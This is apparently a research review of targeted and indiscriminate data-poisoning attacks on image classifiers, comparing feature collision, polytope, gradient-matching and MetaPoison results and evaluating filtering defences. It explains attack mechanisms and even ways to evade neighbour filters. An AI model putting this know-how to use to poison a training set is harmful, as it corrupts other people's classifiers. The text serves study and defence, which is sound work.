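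The changes to pre-training behind this drop seem to make the extractor harder to attack in the first place, whether or not the victim trains it further. They hurt the attack on frozen extractors just as much, so the drop is not clearly further evidence that good networks learn to separate the poisons from the target during fine-tuning. When Schwarzschild and colleagues tested convex polytope on victims who trained only the head, its success fell from 88% to 37% with Adam. That is a drop of 51 points, compared with 50 for feature collision.

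The strict pixel limit removes most of the watermark. Where the target and the base image differ by 100 on the 0 to 255 scale, a 30% watermark changes the pixel by 30, but the limit allows only 8. The resulting 7% is only a little above the roughly 3% that ordinary mistakes would produce in an AlexNet with 74% accuracy. The tight limit also makes the collision harder, so this result doesn't isolate the watermark's effect. It shows, though, that the 92% is not evidence about poisons that are hard to see.

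The fine-tuned network seems to have learned to link the base class to the particular arrangement of pixels that all fifty watermarks shared. The attack worked on mirrored photographs of the aeroplanes only 7% of the time. Mirroring changes the arrangement of pixels but not the aeroplane, so the attack should have worked more often if the network had learned that aeroplanes of this kind are frogs.

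The ResNet-18 result is close to its own error floor of about 1.4% and fits the idea that larger modern networks separate the images more easily. But the attack's settings were made for a small AlexNet, so it may never have produced a close collision on ResNet-18. Schwarzschild and colleagues report no feature distances that would rule this out.

Another experiment varied the size of the training set while keeping poisons at 1% of the images. The attack succeeded 46% of the time with five poisons among 500 images, 67% with 25 among 2,500, and 78% with 500 among 50,000. A larger set also means more training steps, so the extra training didn't undo the attack here either. Watermarked poisons seem to strengthen one another, as the sum of their gradients suggests.

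### Training only some of the layers

Many victims train the head and part of the feature extractor, such as its last few layers. An exact collision should survive if the victim trains only the layers above it, because those layers still receive identical activations for the poison and the target. If the victim also trains a layer at or below the collision, training may break it. A collision in the last hidden layer is therefore at risk as soon as the victim unfreezes that layer, while a collision several layers earlier could survive the training of everything above it.

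The attack papers by Shafahi, Zhu and Aghakhani and their colleagues test only victims who train the head alone and victims who train every layer. Unfreezing one more layer at a time from the head downwards, with the same poisons, starting weights and learning rate, would show how many layers the victim must train before the poison separates from the target. It would also test Shafahi and colleagues' claim that changes in the early layers cause this separation. If they are right, the poison should stay next to the target until the victim unfreezes those layers.

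The hidden-trigger backdoor attack also uses feature collision, but its poisons collide with images that carry a small patch, which later triggers the mistake on new pictures. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' reproduction, the attack succeeded 69% of the time against victims that trained only the last layer of the attacker's own network. But *Sleeper Agent* (2021), which develops a hidden-trigger attack without feature collision, describes the collision version as ineffective against networks trained from scratch.

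## Why do these poisons mostly fail against training from scratch, and why not always?

A fine-tuned network starts training with the collision already in place, though training may undo it. The collision doesn't yet exist when a victim starts training from scratch. The attacker can still make the altered ship collide with the frog in a surrogate network, but the victim's features form later, from different starting values, and with the poison in the training set from the first step.

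Huang and colleagues say feature collision fails in this setting because it needs "a pre-existing feature extractor". The attacker technically has one, the surrogate, but nothing ensures that the extractor the victim trains will represent a few slightly altered ship images the way the surrogate does.

### At first the poison is just another ship

An extractor with random weights should give the poison features close to those of the ship photograph it was made from. Suppose the attacker can change each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255, and pixel values in ordinary photographs have a standard deviation of about 64. Two unrelated photographs then typically differ by about 64√2, or 90, at each pixel value, so the attacker's change is at most about 9% of that difference. In the surrogate, this small change could move the ship's features to the frog's because the attacker fitted it to the surrogate's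 weights. The change has no relation to random weights, so it should shift the features they produce about as much as any other change of that size.

The network also learns from the poison roughly what it would learn from the clean ship. Write δ for the attacker's change to the pixels and take all gradients with respect to the weights. For a small δ,

∇ℓ(x_b + δ) ≈ ∇ℓ(x_b) + M δ,

where the matrix M describes how the gradient changes with the pixels. The first term comes from the unaltered ship, and the attacker controls only the second. Feature collision chooses δ for its effect on the surrogate's features. Nothing in that choice makes M δ point towards weights that would label the frog "ship".

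Later in training, the poison also counteracts the sensitivity that the collision relies on. The toy extractor of the previous section, f = u + a v, started with a = 10, and fine-tuning had to bring a below 5 before the poison's feature was back among those of the ships. In training from scratch, a starts near zero, so the poison (−1, 0.2) has a feature close to −1, among the ships, and each step on its label "ship" lowers a slightly. Training on natural photographs may tend to raise a as a by-product, as it presumably did in the surrogate, but the poison counteracts that rise from the start. Changes in a don't move the target's feature, because its v is 0.

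### Three hundred networks for each attack

The from-scratch part of the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues measures how little is left of the attacks. The attacker has one ResNet-18 and may alter 500 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of the base class, by up to 8 out of 255. The victim trains a new ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 or VGG11 on all 50,000 images for 200 epochs, with random crops and mirror images that also affect the poisons. Each attack gets 100 combinations of target and base images, and each architecture faces all of them. The table gives success rates in percent, including those of Witches' Brew, the attack that Geiping and colleagues designed for this kind of victim:

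| Victim | Witches' Brew | Bullseye polytope | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 45 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| MobileNetV2 | 25 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| VGG11 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| All three | 26.00 | 2.33 | 1.33 | 0.67 |

Ordinary mistakes could account for much of the three older attacks' success. Clean networks trained this way classify 95.0% of the test images correctly with a ResNet-18 and 93.4% with a MobileNetV2. By the same estimate as for the frozen extractors, they would assign a target to a randomly chosen base class about 0.6% or 0.7% of the time, so we would expect about two successes in 300 networks without any poison. Feature collision had four successes, convex polytope two and bullseye polytope seven. Only bullseye polytope's result suggests a real effect, and only weakly, because the three architectures were tested on the same targets, so one frog that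 looks like a ship could count as three successes.

Knowing the victim's architecture didn't help the attacks either. The ResNet-18 victims differed from the surrogate only in their weights, yet neither feature collision nor convex polytope succeeded against any of them.

The mismatch between the attacker's surrogate and the victim's network removes most of the attack's success. Bullseye polytope succeeded 85% of the time on the attacker's own extractor, but only 10% of the time on a frozen ResNet-18 with other weights, where the poison can't influence the features. That 10% is about 8 points above the victim's ordinary errors. When the victim trains a ResNet-18 from scratch, the margin is 2 or 3 points, so joint training may remove a few more points. This split is approximate because the frozen and from-scratch tests use different numbers of poisons and training images.

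### Attacks that aim at the training process

Witches' Brew shows that some poisons work even when the surrogate and victim differ. The attacks that work against victims trained from scratch optimise how training on the poison changes the weights, rather than trying to give the poison a particular feature vector.

MetaPoison, the attack by Huang and colleagues, simulates a small piece of the victim's training. It trains a partly trained surrogate for two more steps on data that include the poisons, then computes the target's loss under the base label. Differentiating through both steps shows how to change the poisons' pixels to lower this loss. The attack averages over 24 surrogates at different stages of training. After each update of the poisons, it trains every surrogate for another epoch and replaces any that have reached the last stage with newly initialised networks. The poisons therefore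 have to work at any point in training and from many initialisations.

Poisons made on only one surrogate were ineffective, and success fell from 60% to 51% when the surrogates always restarted from the same initial weights.

With 500 poisons in CIFAR-10, MetaPoison succeeded between 40% and 90% of the time on three architectures and two pairs of classes. Huang and colleagues also tried feature-collision poisons on one of these pairs, with dogs as base images and birds as targets, and had 0% success at every number of poisons. MetaPoison also did better than feature collision against a fine-tuned AlexNet, where it reached 100% success with about 25 poisons and no watermark.

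MetaPoison's poisons also take time to work. Huang and colleagues trained 72 ResNet20 networks on clean data, 72 with 0.5% poisons and 72 with 5%, all with the same target bird. At the start, the networks in all three groups were about equally far from calling the bird a dog. During training, the clean networks moved further from this mistake, those with 5% poisons came to make it almost every time, and those with 0.5% ended near the boundary between the two classes. Training and validation accuracy looked the same in all three groups.

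Huang and colleagues' feature plots suggest how such an attack moves the target. In a successfully poisoned network, the poisons lay among images of the target's class in the earlier layers. They joined their own class only in the last hidden layer, and the target moved with them. Feature collision instead makes the poison resemble the target in the surrogate's last hidden layer. If the victim trains its features, training on the poison's correct label moves it back to its own class in that layer. The plots cover only individual successful attacks, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how common it is.

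Witches' Brew needs only one surrogate, already trained, whose weights stay fixed. It changes the poisons to increase

cos(∇ℓ(x_t, B), Σ ∇ℓ(x_j, B)),

the cosine between the gradient for the target under the base label B and the summed gradients of the poisons x_j under their correct label B. Geiping and colleagues call this gradient matching.

The attack aligns the poisons' gradient with the target's gradient at one setting of the weights, but the alignment persists at others. Across the victim's training batches, the average cosine between the training gradient and the target's gradient stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data. In a clean run it was positive only in the first phase and then turned negative, so normal training was moving the network away from misclassifying the target. The attack also scales to ImageNet, where changing pixel values by at most 8 out of 255 in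 0.05% of the training images succeeded 80% of the time against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch.

This alignment may carry over to new weights when a feature collision doesn't partly because the two objectives favor different poisons as the limit on pixel changes is loosened. With no limit, the best poison for gradient matching is a copy of the target, which has the right gradient at any weights. Feature collision only requires the surrogate's last hidden layer to give both images the same vector, even if they have little in common in their pixels or in the earlier layers.

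### One recipe, three objectives

A more controlled comparison comes from Geiping and colleagues' own experiments on CIFAR-10. They kept the rest of their method the same and replaced only the objective, once with feature collision's and once with bullseye polytope's. Each attack used a single surrogate and poisoned 1% of the data. They chose ten targets and trained eight newly initialised victims on each poisoned dataset. Success rates are again in percent:

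| Objective | Six-layer network, budget 32 out of 255 | ResNet-18, budget 16 out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.25 | 90.00 |
| Bullseye polytope | 78.75 | 3.75 |
| Feature collision | 52.50 | 1.25 |

On ResNet-18, the objective accounts for nearly all the difference in attack success. Augmentation also matters. When victims cropped and mirrored their training images, gradient matching's success rate dropped from 100% to 32.5%, and it recovered to 91.25% once the attacker applied the same random changes while optimising the poisons. But the comparison of objectives applied these changes for all three, so augmentation can't explain the difference between them.

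The results on the six-layer network are much harder to reconcile with the idea that a collision needs the victim's exact extractor. Geiping and colleagues attribute the older objectives' success there to the network being shallower. That may be right, but the two columns also differ in the perturbation budget and in the victim's initial learning rate, which was 0.01 for the small network and 0.1 for ResNet-18.

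The budget could matter a great deal, since the pixel change of 30 in the earlier watermark example fits within a budget of 32 but not within 16. Neither of the older objectives includes a watermark, but optimising them may still reproduce parts of the target in the poison, as when Zhu and colleagues' hook acquired a fish's tail. A visible piece of the target would help the attack whatever the network's weights. If so, feature collision's 52.5% need not conflict with the 0% that Huang and colleagues found, since their standard limit on pixel changes was 8. Testing the small network at 16 and ResNet-18 at 32 would show whether the depth or the budget is responsible.

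### Eleven successes out of 25

Bullseye polytope is a large exception to the usual failure against training from scratch on TinyImageNet, the second dataset in the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues. The dataset has 200 classes with 500 training images each. Under the strict budget, the attacker alters 250 images, and the victim trains a VGG16 from scratch on the whole dataset. Bullseye polytope succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 32% for Witches' Brew, 4% for feature collision and 0% for convex polytope.

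Each attack had only 25 trials, to save computation, so these rates represent 11, 8, 1 and 0 successes. The top two rates each have a standard error of about 10 percentage points. They differ by 12 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 14, so the data don't show whether bullseye polytope is really better than Witches' Brew here.

The trials do show that bullseye polytope works. It succeeded in 11 of 25, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 65% for its success rate. Clean VGG16 networks are 58.7% accurate on this dataset, so if their errors were spread evenly over the 199 wrong classes, they would pick a given base class only about 0.2% of the time. Bullseye polytope's advantage over feature collision is also hard to attribute to chance. If the two attacks were equally good, a split of at least eleven successes to one in bullseye polytope's favour would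 occur in about one in a thousand such comparisons.

Schwarzschild and colleagues don't state outright which data the surrogate in this test was trained on. Their appendix lists VGG16 networks trained on all 200 classes, which would be the natural choice. The victim's architecture is also uncertain, because it is a VGG16 in the paper but a VGG11 on their online results page. That page covers the same six attacks as the paper and doesn't report a repeat of the experiment.

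### What could explain the exception?

No experiment isolates the cause, so every explanation here is a conjecture. One candidate is the share of the base class that the attacker controls. The 250 poisons in TinyImageNet make up half of their class, while the 500 in CIFAR-10 make up a tenth of theirs. A network that sees as many altered as clean images of a class has to learn much of what it knows about that class from the poisons. The number of poisons and their share of the whole training set can't be the reason, because both are lower on TinyImageNet, where the share is 0.25% instead of 1%.

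A shared architecture is another possible explanation, if the victim was indeed a VGG16 like the surrogate. On CIFAR-10, however, bullseye polytope reached only 3% when both networks were ResNet-18s. Perhaps two separately trained VGG16s resemble each other more than two ResNet-18s do. VGG networks are plain stacks of layers, without the shortcut connections that carry signals past some layers in a ResNet. The six-layer network on which bullseye polytope reached 78.75% is also a plain stack, but two cases with different datasets and budgets are weak evidence for a rule.

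Thin margins could also contribute. A network that chooses among 200 classes and is wrong two times in five probably classifies many images correctly by only a small lead over another class, so a small push is enough to change the label. Xu and colleagues propose measuring how easily a target can be pushed into a given base class by its "poisoning distance", the size of the smallest single gradient step, taken on the target under the base label, that makes a clean network give the target that label. If thin margins explain the exception, these distances should be much shorter on TinyImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

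Xu and colleagues' results are also a reason not to rely on the exact figure of 44%. They used gradient matching to attack 100 aeroplane images with each of the nine possible base classes, and trained eight networks from scratch for each combination. The attack succeeded 78.94% of the time on average, but it succeeded every time for 58.67% of the combinations and less than 40% of the time for 17.44%. Because success varies so much between targets, another sample of 25 targets could give a noticeably different average.

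One weakness of all three explanations is that the factors they cite should help any poison. Witches' Brew did worse on TinyImageNet (32%) than on CIFAR-10 with matching architectures (45%). Its smaller share of the training set might have cancelled out a gain, but feature collision and convex polytope also failed to benefit, staying close to zero. A good explanation has to account for why bullseye polytope benefited and those two didn't.

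The poisons' large share of the class may matter only if they meet their condition well. A TinyImageNet picture has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 pixel values, four times as many as a CIFAR-10 picture, and on the shared frozen extractor bullseye polytope was the only attack to use this extra room to reach a 100% success rate. If its 250 poisons also average out near the target in whatever features two VGG16s have in common, half of the base class would be centred near the target, and the victim could hardly learn the class without also assigning the target to it. The poisons of the other two attacks met their conditions less well on the surrogate, so less of their effect would transfer to the victim.

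With frozen extractors on TinyImageNet, bullseye polytope succeeded only 10.5% of the time on architectures other than the surrogate's. For this idea to hold, either the shared features must be specific to VGG16, or the larger poisoned share of the class must make up for a poor match. To test the effect of the share, one could alter only 50 images of a TinyImageNet class, or 2,500 of the 5,000 ships in CIFAR-10. Using VGG16 as both surrogate and victim on CIFAR-10, with the usual 500 poisons, would test the effect of the architecture.

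## How exposed is someone who trains a head on a public extractor today?

Someone who downloads a published extractor and trains only a head is exposed because the attacker can download the same extractor, which stays frozen while the head is trained. The attacker only has to guess which extractor the victim uses. If the victim trained from scratch instead, the attacker couldn't copy the weights in advance.

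Well-known public extractors include CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions, and DINOv2, which Meta trained on pictures without labels. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, write that practitioners with limited budgets are gradually adopting such extractors and training only a linear layer on top. Müller and Böttinger (2021), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning*, already called the practice common for images. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), a study of how to find wrong labels in training data, uses two frozen DINOv2 networks with 22 million and 87 million weights as ready-made tools. These papers show that the practice is common, but none measures how many classifiers depend on it.

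There seems to be no published test of feature collision, convex polytope or bullseye polytope on a CLIP or DINO extractor. In their 2026 tests of feature collision and bullseye polytope, Han and colleagues give the attacker the victim's pre-trained extractor, but they follow the protocol of the 2021 benchmark. In principle, the newer extractors give the attacker more freedom, because there are more pixel values to adjust for each feature. A 224 by 224 picture has 150,528 pixel values, and the two DINOv2 networks return 384 and 768 features, which makes 392 or 196 pixel values per feature. A CIFAR-10 picture and a ResNet-18 give only six pixel values per feature. But the difficulty of a collision also depends on how far small pixel changes move the features, and that may be different in networks trained on far more pictures.

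### Between frozen and trained

Some users train a little more than the head. They may insert adapters, which are small trainable layers, into the frozen network. Or they may use a low-rank update, which freezes a layer's weight matrix W and adds a trainable product UVᵀ, where U and V are narrow matrices with r columns each. For a 768 × 768 matrix and r = 8, the user trains 12,288 numbers, about 2% of the 589,824 in W.

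The position of the new weights matters more than their number. An adapter placed after the extractor receives only φ(x), so it works like a nonlinear head. If the poison and target have identical features, they still match after the adapter, but the convex-hull guarantee no longer holds because it requires a linear head. Adapters and low-rank updates inside the extractor change φ. They usually have no effect at the start, so the poison begins next to the target, but training may then separate the two, as in end-to-end fine-tuning.

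In principle, even r = 1 is enough to separate the poison from the target. Let h_p and h_t be the inputs that a layer receives for the poison and the target. If they are not parallel, there is a vector v with v · h_t = 0 and v · h_p ≠ 0, and the update uvᵀ moves the poison's output along u without moving the target's. Training may not find such an update, though. Without tests of the three attacks on such victims, the best guess is that their exposure lies between the frozen and the fine-tuned results.

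A poison's effect may also be temporary. According to the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), feature collision gradually wears off if the victim later retrains on new clean data, either end to end or layer by layer.

### Known weights do not guarantee success

Schwarzschild and colleagues changed the original convex polytope experiment one part at a time. The victim always trains a head on the attacker's own ResNet-18, with five poisons among 500 images:

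| Change to the experiment | Success rate of convex polytope |
|---|---|
| None | 88% |
| No pixel may change by more than 8 out of 255 | 80% |
| Mirrored target photograph at test time | 40% |
| Pre-training with augmentation and SGD | 19.09% or 12% |
| Pre-training on CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10 | 100% |

The paper gives 19.09% in its main text and 12% in its appendix. The 12% figure fits the stated 100 trials, which can only produce whole percentages. With either figure, the attack lost most of its effectiveness even though the attacker still had the exact weights.

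Augmentation is the more likely cause of this drop. Schwarzschild and colleagues attribute part of it to SGD, but the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18s they list were all trained with SGD, including those without augmentation. Normalisation can't have caused it, because the unchanged experiment already included it. Augmentation also raised the ResNet-18's test accuracy from 87% to 95%.

In the last row of the table, convex polytope succeeded every time, even though the CIFAR-100 extractors in the paper's list were also trained with SGD and augmentation. So these training methods don't protect a victim by themselves. They may have helped in the earlier test because the extractor had learned to separate frogs from ships on the same dataset that the victim then used to train the head. An extractor trained on other classes probably clusters the frogs less tightly, so fewer of them are near the target to hold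 the boundary in place.

Separate pre-training data doesn't guarantee that the attack succeeds either. In the benchmark, which also pre-trains on CIFAR-100, five convex polytope poisons among 500 images succeeded only 19% of the time. There the attacker had a tighter pixel budget, and the victim trained the head with SGD, a lower learning rate and augmentation.

Someone who uses a public extractor today resembles both cases. The extractor has usually not been trained on the user's own pictures, as in the test with 100% success, but it may still separate the user's classes very well. Lu and colleagues reached 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a linear head on a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet, and 98.9% with a vision transformer. So the convex polytope results don't settle how such a user would fare. Bullseye polytope's 85% in the benchmark is stronger evidence of risk, since the attack reached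 it under the tight budget, on separate data and with augmentation.

Feature collision's success fell from 92% to 16% in a test that both used separate pre-training data and replaced the AlexNet with a ResNet-18. That replacement alone had reduced success to 4%, so separate data may even have helped the attack. The paper's headings reflect these mixed results, with "Proper transfer learning may be less vulnerable" in the main text and "Properly Transfer Learned Models Are Vulnerable" in the appendix.

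An attacker also has to get enough poisons into the training set. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class and counted how many of the first 100 results came from the same source. The largest source supplied nine of the ship pictures, and the count for other classes ranged from five for frogs to fourteen for dogs. Someone who collected fifty ship pictures this way would get four or five from the largest source, so whoever controls that source could barely manage an attack with five poisons. An attack with 25 poisons would need pictures on many sites.

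### A target seen from other angles

The attacker may not know exactly which photograph the finished classifier will receive. When the target was mirrored, feature collision succeeded 7% of the time, but those victims had fine-tuned the whole network. Convex polytope's 40% success rate on mirrored targets is more relevant to a frozen extractor. However, that extractor was trained without augmentation, so its training did little to make it represent a picture and its mirror image alike.

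Many public extractors have learned to give similar features to altered versions of the same picture. In the contrastive training that Lu and colleagues describe, the network learns this from pairs of altered versions, such as two different crops of one picture. If mirroring is among the alterations, a mirrored target should stay close to the original in feature space, and a poison made for one would be more likely to work on the other. Training that makes an extractor more reliable for its users could also make the attack less dependent on the exact photograph, though no test of the three attacks has measured this.

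The multi-view version of bullseye polytope, described earlier, addresses this problem. Aghakhani and colleagues tested it on pictures of cars on a turntable, taken every three or four degrees. They attacked the 14 cars that the clean networks recognised more than 90% of the time, and used "frog" rather than "ship" as the base class because the networks already tended to mistake cars for ships. The attack used five photographs of each target car, taken 72 degrees apart, so every unseen view was within 36 degrees of one of them. Its success rate on unseen views was 49.56%, about 14 percentage points higher than convex polytope's.

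These victims did not have the surrogates' weights, so a shared extractor might give the attacker a higher success rate. On the other hand, the object, background and lighting stayed the same, while the appearance of a car on a street would vary more. The experiment shows that the attack isn't tied to a single photograph if the attacker has pictures of the object from all sides.

### Why a collision is easy to see in feature space

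A victim with a frozen extractor can compute every training image's features before training the head, and those features will not change afterwards. This gives the victim a chance to find the poisons without knowing which image is the target. For example, a poison that collides with a typical frog photograph is labelled "ship", but its neighbours in feature space are frogs. The closer the collision, the more clearly the poison stands out.

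Deep k-nearest-neighbours filtering looks for this pattern. For every training image it finds the k closest images in feature space, and it deletes the image if its label isn't the most common one among them. Centroid filtering instead computes the mean feature vector of each class and deletes a fixed share of the images farthest from it. Aghakhani and colleagues tried both against bullseye polytope, with 500 training images, fifty per class. The table gives the attack's success rate and the average number of clean images lost:

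| Defence | Success, 5 poisons | Clean images lost | Success, 10 poisons | Clean images lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.50% | 0 | 57.75% | 0 |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 1 | 20.50% | 33 | 49.25% | 34 |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 8 | 1.25% | 21 | 31.25% | 22 |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 18 | 0.00% | 21 | 3.00% | 21 |
| Centroid, 10% of each class | 0.25% | 45 | 37.50% | 45 |
| Centroid, 18% of each class | 0.00% | 85 | 3.00% | 81 |

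The attack is stopped when k is large enough for frogs to outnumber ships among a poison's k nearest neighbours. Suppose n poisons lie close together among the frogs, with no clean ships nearby. Each poison's neighbours then include at most n − 1 other poisons, and the rest are frogs. The frogs are sure to outnumber the ships if k − (n − 1) > n − 1, which means k > 2(n − 1). The threshold is therefore 8 for five poisons and 18 for ten. In the experiments, the attack's success rate with five poisons fell from 1.25% at k = 8 to zero at k = 10. With ten poisons, it fell from 3% at k = 18 to 0.25% at k = 22.

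Convex polytope poisons are easier to filter out because fewer of them have another ship as their nearest neighbour. With five poisons, filtering with k = 1 was enough to reduce the attack's success rate from 37.25% to 6.75%.

Centroid filtering deletes more clean images because the victim doesn't know which class contains poisons and has to delete the same share of each. It also fails when poisons make up a large part of their class. If the poisons lie at a distance D from the clean ships' mean and form a share s of the class, they pull the class mean towards them by sD, which leaves them only (1 − s)D from it. With five poisons among fifty ships, the poisons are 0.9D from the class mean, while the clean ships' mean is only 0.1D from it. With 25 poisons, both distances are 0.5D and the filter can no longer separate the poisons from the clean ships. In that case, deleting 40% of the training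 set only lowered bullseye polytope's success from 75% to 70%.

### When the neighbours do not give the poison away

Nearest-neighbours filtering needs enough training images of the target's class. If the target is a frog and the training set contains fewer frogs than poisons, the frogs can't outvote the poisons, however large k is. Aghakhani and colleagues found that the poisons went undetected in most such cases. Rare classes are therefore harder to protect, and so are unusual targets with few images of their own class nearby.

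The attack is also hard to stop when the target belongs to none of the victim's classes. Aghakhani and colleagues made poisons from the ship class to target photographs of flowers. The images around such a target come from several classes, so no single class easily outnumbers the poisons. With k = 50, the attack still succeeded 66% of the time, whereas the same setting stopped it completely for an ordinary CIFAR-10 target. The victim needed k above 150 to stop the attack on the flowers, and lost 45 clean images in doing so.

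None of these attackers knew about the filter. One who expected it could add altered ships near the other poisons, solely to give them neighbours with the right label. The tests also used victims whose weights differed from the surrogates'. On a shared extractor, feature collision should be easier to detect because the poisons lie closer to the target. This may not be true of bullseye polytope, because the poisons' average can become more accurate without any single poison moving closer to the frogs.

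The victim should also inspect the features that the head will use. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* compares label checks in frozen DINOv2 features with checks in the features of a network trained on the poisoned labels, and treats the DINOv2 features as independent of those labels. That independence is useful against the backdoors the paper studies, which change only labels, but less useful against a collision, which alters the pixels for one particular extractor. If the victim trains a head on CLIP but checks the images with DINOv2, a poison made for CLIP may look like an ordinary ship in DINOv2's features and pass the check.

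### Attacks on overall accuracy

Some poisoning attacks try to make the classifier worse on all images. Lu and colleagues study these on fixed extractors. Their main method, gradient cancelling, first chooses weights ω for a head that performs badly. It then looks for poisons that satisfy

∇ℓ(clean data; ω) + ∇ℓ(poisons; ω) = 0,

so that a head with these weights has no gradient to follow. For a linear head with cross-entropy loss, this is especially powerful, because the loss is convex and any point with zero gradient is a global minimum.

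A second method, feature matching, splits the task in two. The attacker calculates which feature vectors would cancel the gradient and then alters ordinary images until they have those features, using the same two-part objective as feature collision. The poisons keep their correct labels. The table shows by how many percentage points each attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker added 1,500 poisons to 50,000 clean images:

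| Fixed extractor | Gradient cancelling, no limits on the images | Gradient cancelling, with limits | Feature matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, pre-trained on CIFAR-10 | 29.54 | 2.50 | 6.30 |
| ResNet-50, pre-trained on ImageNet | 39.35 | 4.40 | 7.21 |
| Vision transformer, pre-trained on ImageNet | 40.12 | 4.28 | 6.33 |
| CLIP image extractor | 41.20 | 4.39 | 7.05 |

(The last three figures for feature matching are from after the victim had removed poisons with abnormal pixel values.)

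The large drops in accuracy come from images that look like noise. In *SaTML Rebuttal*, their reply to reviewers, Lu and colleagues report that Sever, a standard filter, reduced the first of these drops from 29.54 points to 1.10. When the poisons have to resemble photographs, 1,500 of them lower the victim's accuracy by only a few points. The difficulty is in making images that produce the calculated feature vectors. When the attacker could insert those vectors directly, accuracy on the ResNet-18 fell by 36.61 points.

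These attacks also depend on the particular extractor. The poisons that lowered accuracy by 29.54 points on the ResNet-18 lowered it by only 6.23 points on a pre-trained ResNet-50.

### Is a fixed extractor safer against these attacks?

In the same reply, Lu and colleagues write that a fixed extractor is less vulnerable than end-to-end training to attacks on overall accuracy. Shafahi and colleagues found the opposite for attacks on a single target. Lu and colleagues' best evidence comes from "unlearnable examples", an attack that slightly alters every training image so that the network learns to rely on the added noise. With an extractor pre-trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 7.55 points if the extractor stayed fixed and by 26.43 if the victim trained it further. It fell by 74.84 points for networks trained from scratch, a figure Lu and colleagues took from the attack's original paper.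 This ordering makes sense because a network that trains its features can learn to detect the noise, while a head can only use what the fixed extractor passes on.

Gradient cancelling fits the claim less well. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, used it against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. With 3% poisons, accuracy fell by 13.73 points, less than half the 29.54-point drop with the fixed extractor. These results contradict a general claim that fixed extractors are safer. They don't show that fixed extractors are more vulnerable in general, because the two experiments differ in clean accuracy and in the bad weights the attacker aimed for.

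The claim is more plausible for poisons that have to look normal. Limits on the poison images removed over 90% of the attack's effect on the fixed ResNet-18. When Lu, Kamath and Yu clipped the pixel values of their poisons for a small network trained on handwritten digits, the accuracy loss fell only from 9.55 to 5.87 points. But clipping is a weaker limit than the one on the ResNet-18 poisons, where they also required each poison to stay close to its original image.

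Müller and Böttinger describe a case in which collisions on a fixed public extractor greatly reduced overall accuracy. Their victim uses active learning, in which a person labels the pictures whose predictions are least certain. The attacker adds 500 pictures from all ten classes, altered so that a public ResNet-50 gives each a feature vector close to zero. No clean picture has such features, so the model's predictions for the altered pictures are very uncertain. On STL-10, a set of small photographs, the pictures selected for labelling included all 500 poisons and no clean pictures, although the clean ones outnumbered the poisons eight to one. Accuracy fell from 86.2% to 34.7%.

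The head can't fit these poisons because they have nearly the same features but ten different labels. They did so much damage mainly because they made up 500 of the 520 pictures the head trained on. A victim who picked at random which pictures to label would have received far fewer poisons. With a two-layer head, accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 70.0%.

Müller and Böttinger report that training the extractor together with the head cancelled this attack completely, but they give no figures. They add that many victims can't use this defence because a ResNet-50 has more than 25 million weights and would overfit a few hundred labelled pictures, which is why these users freeze the extractor.
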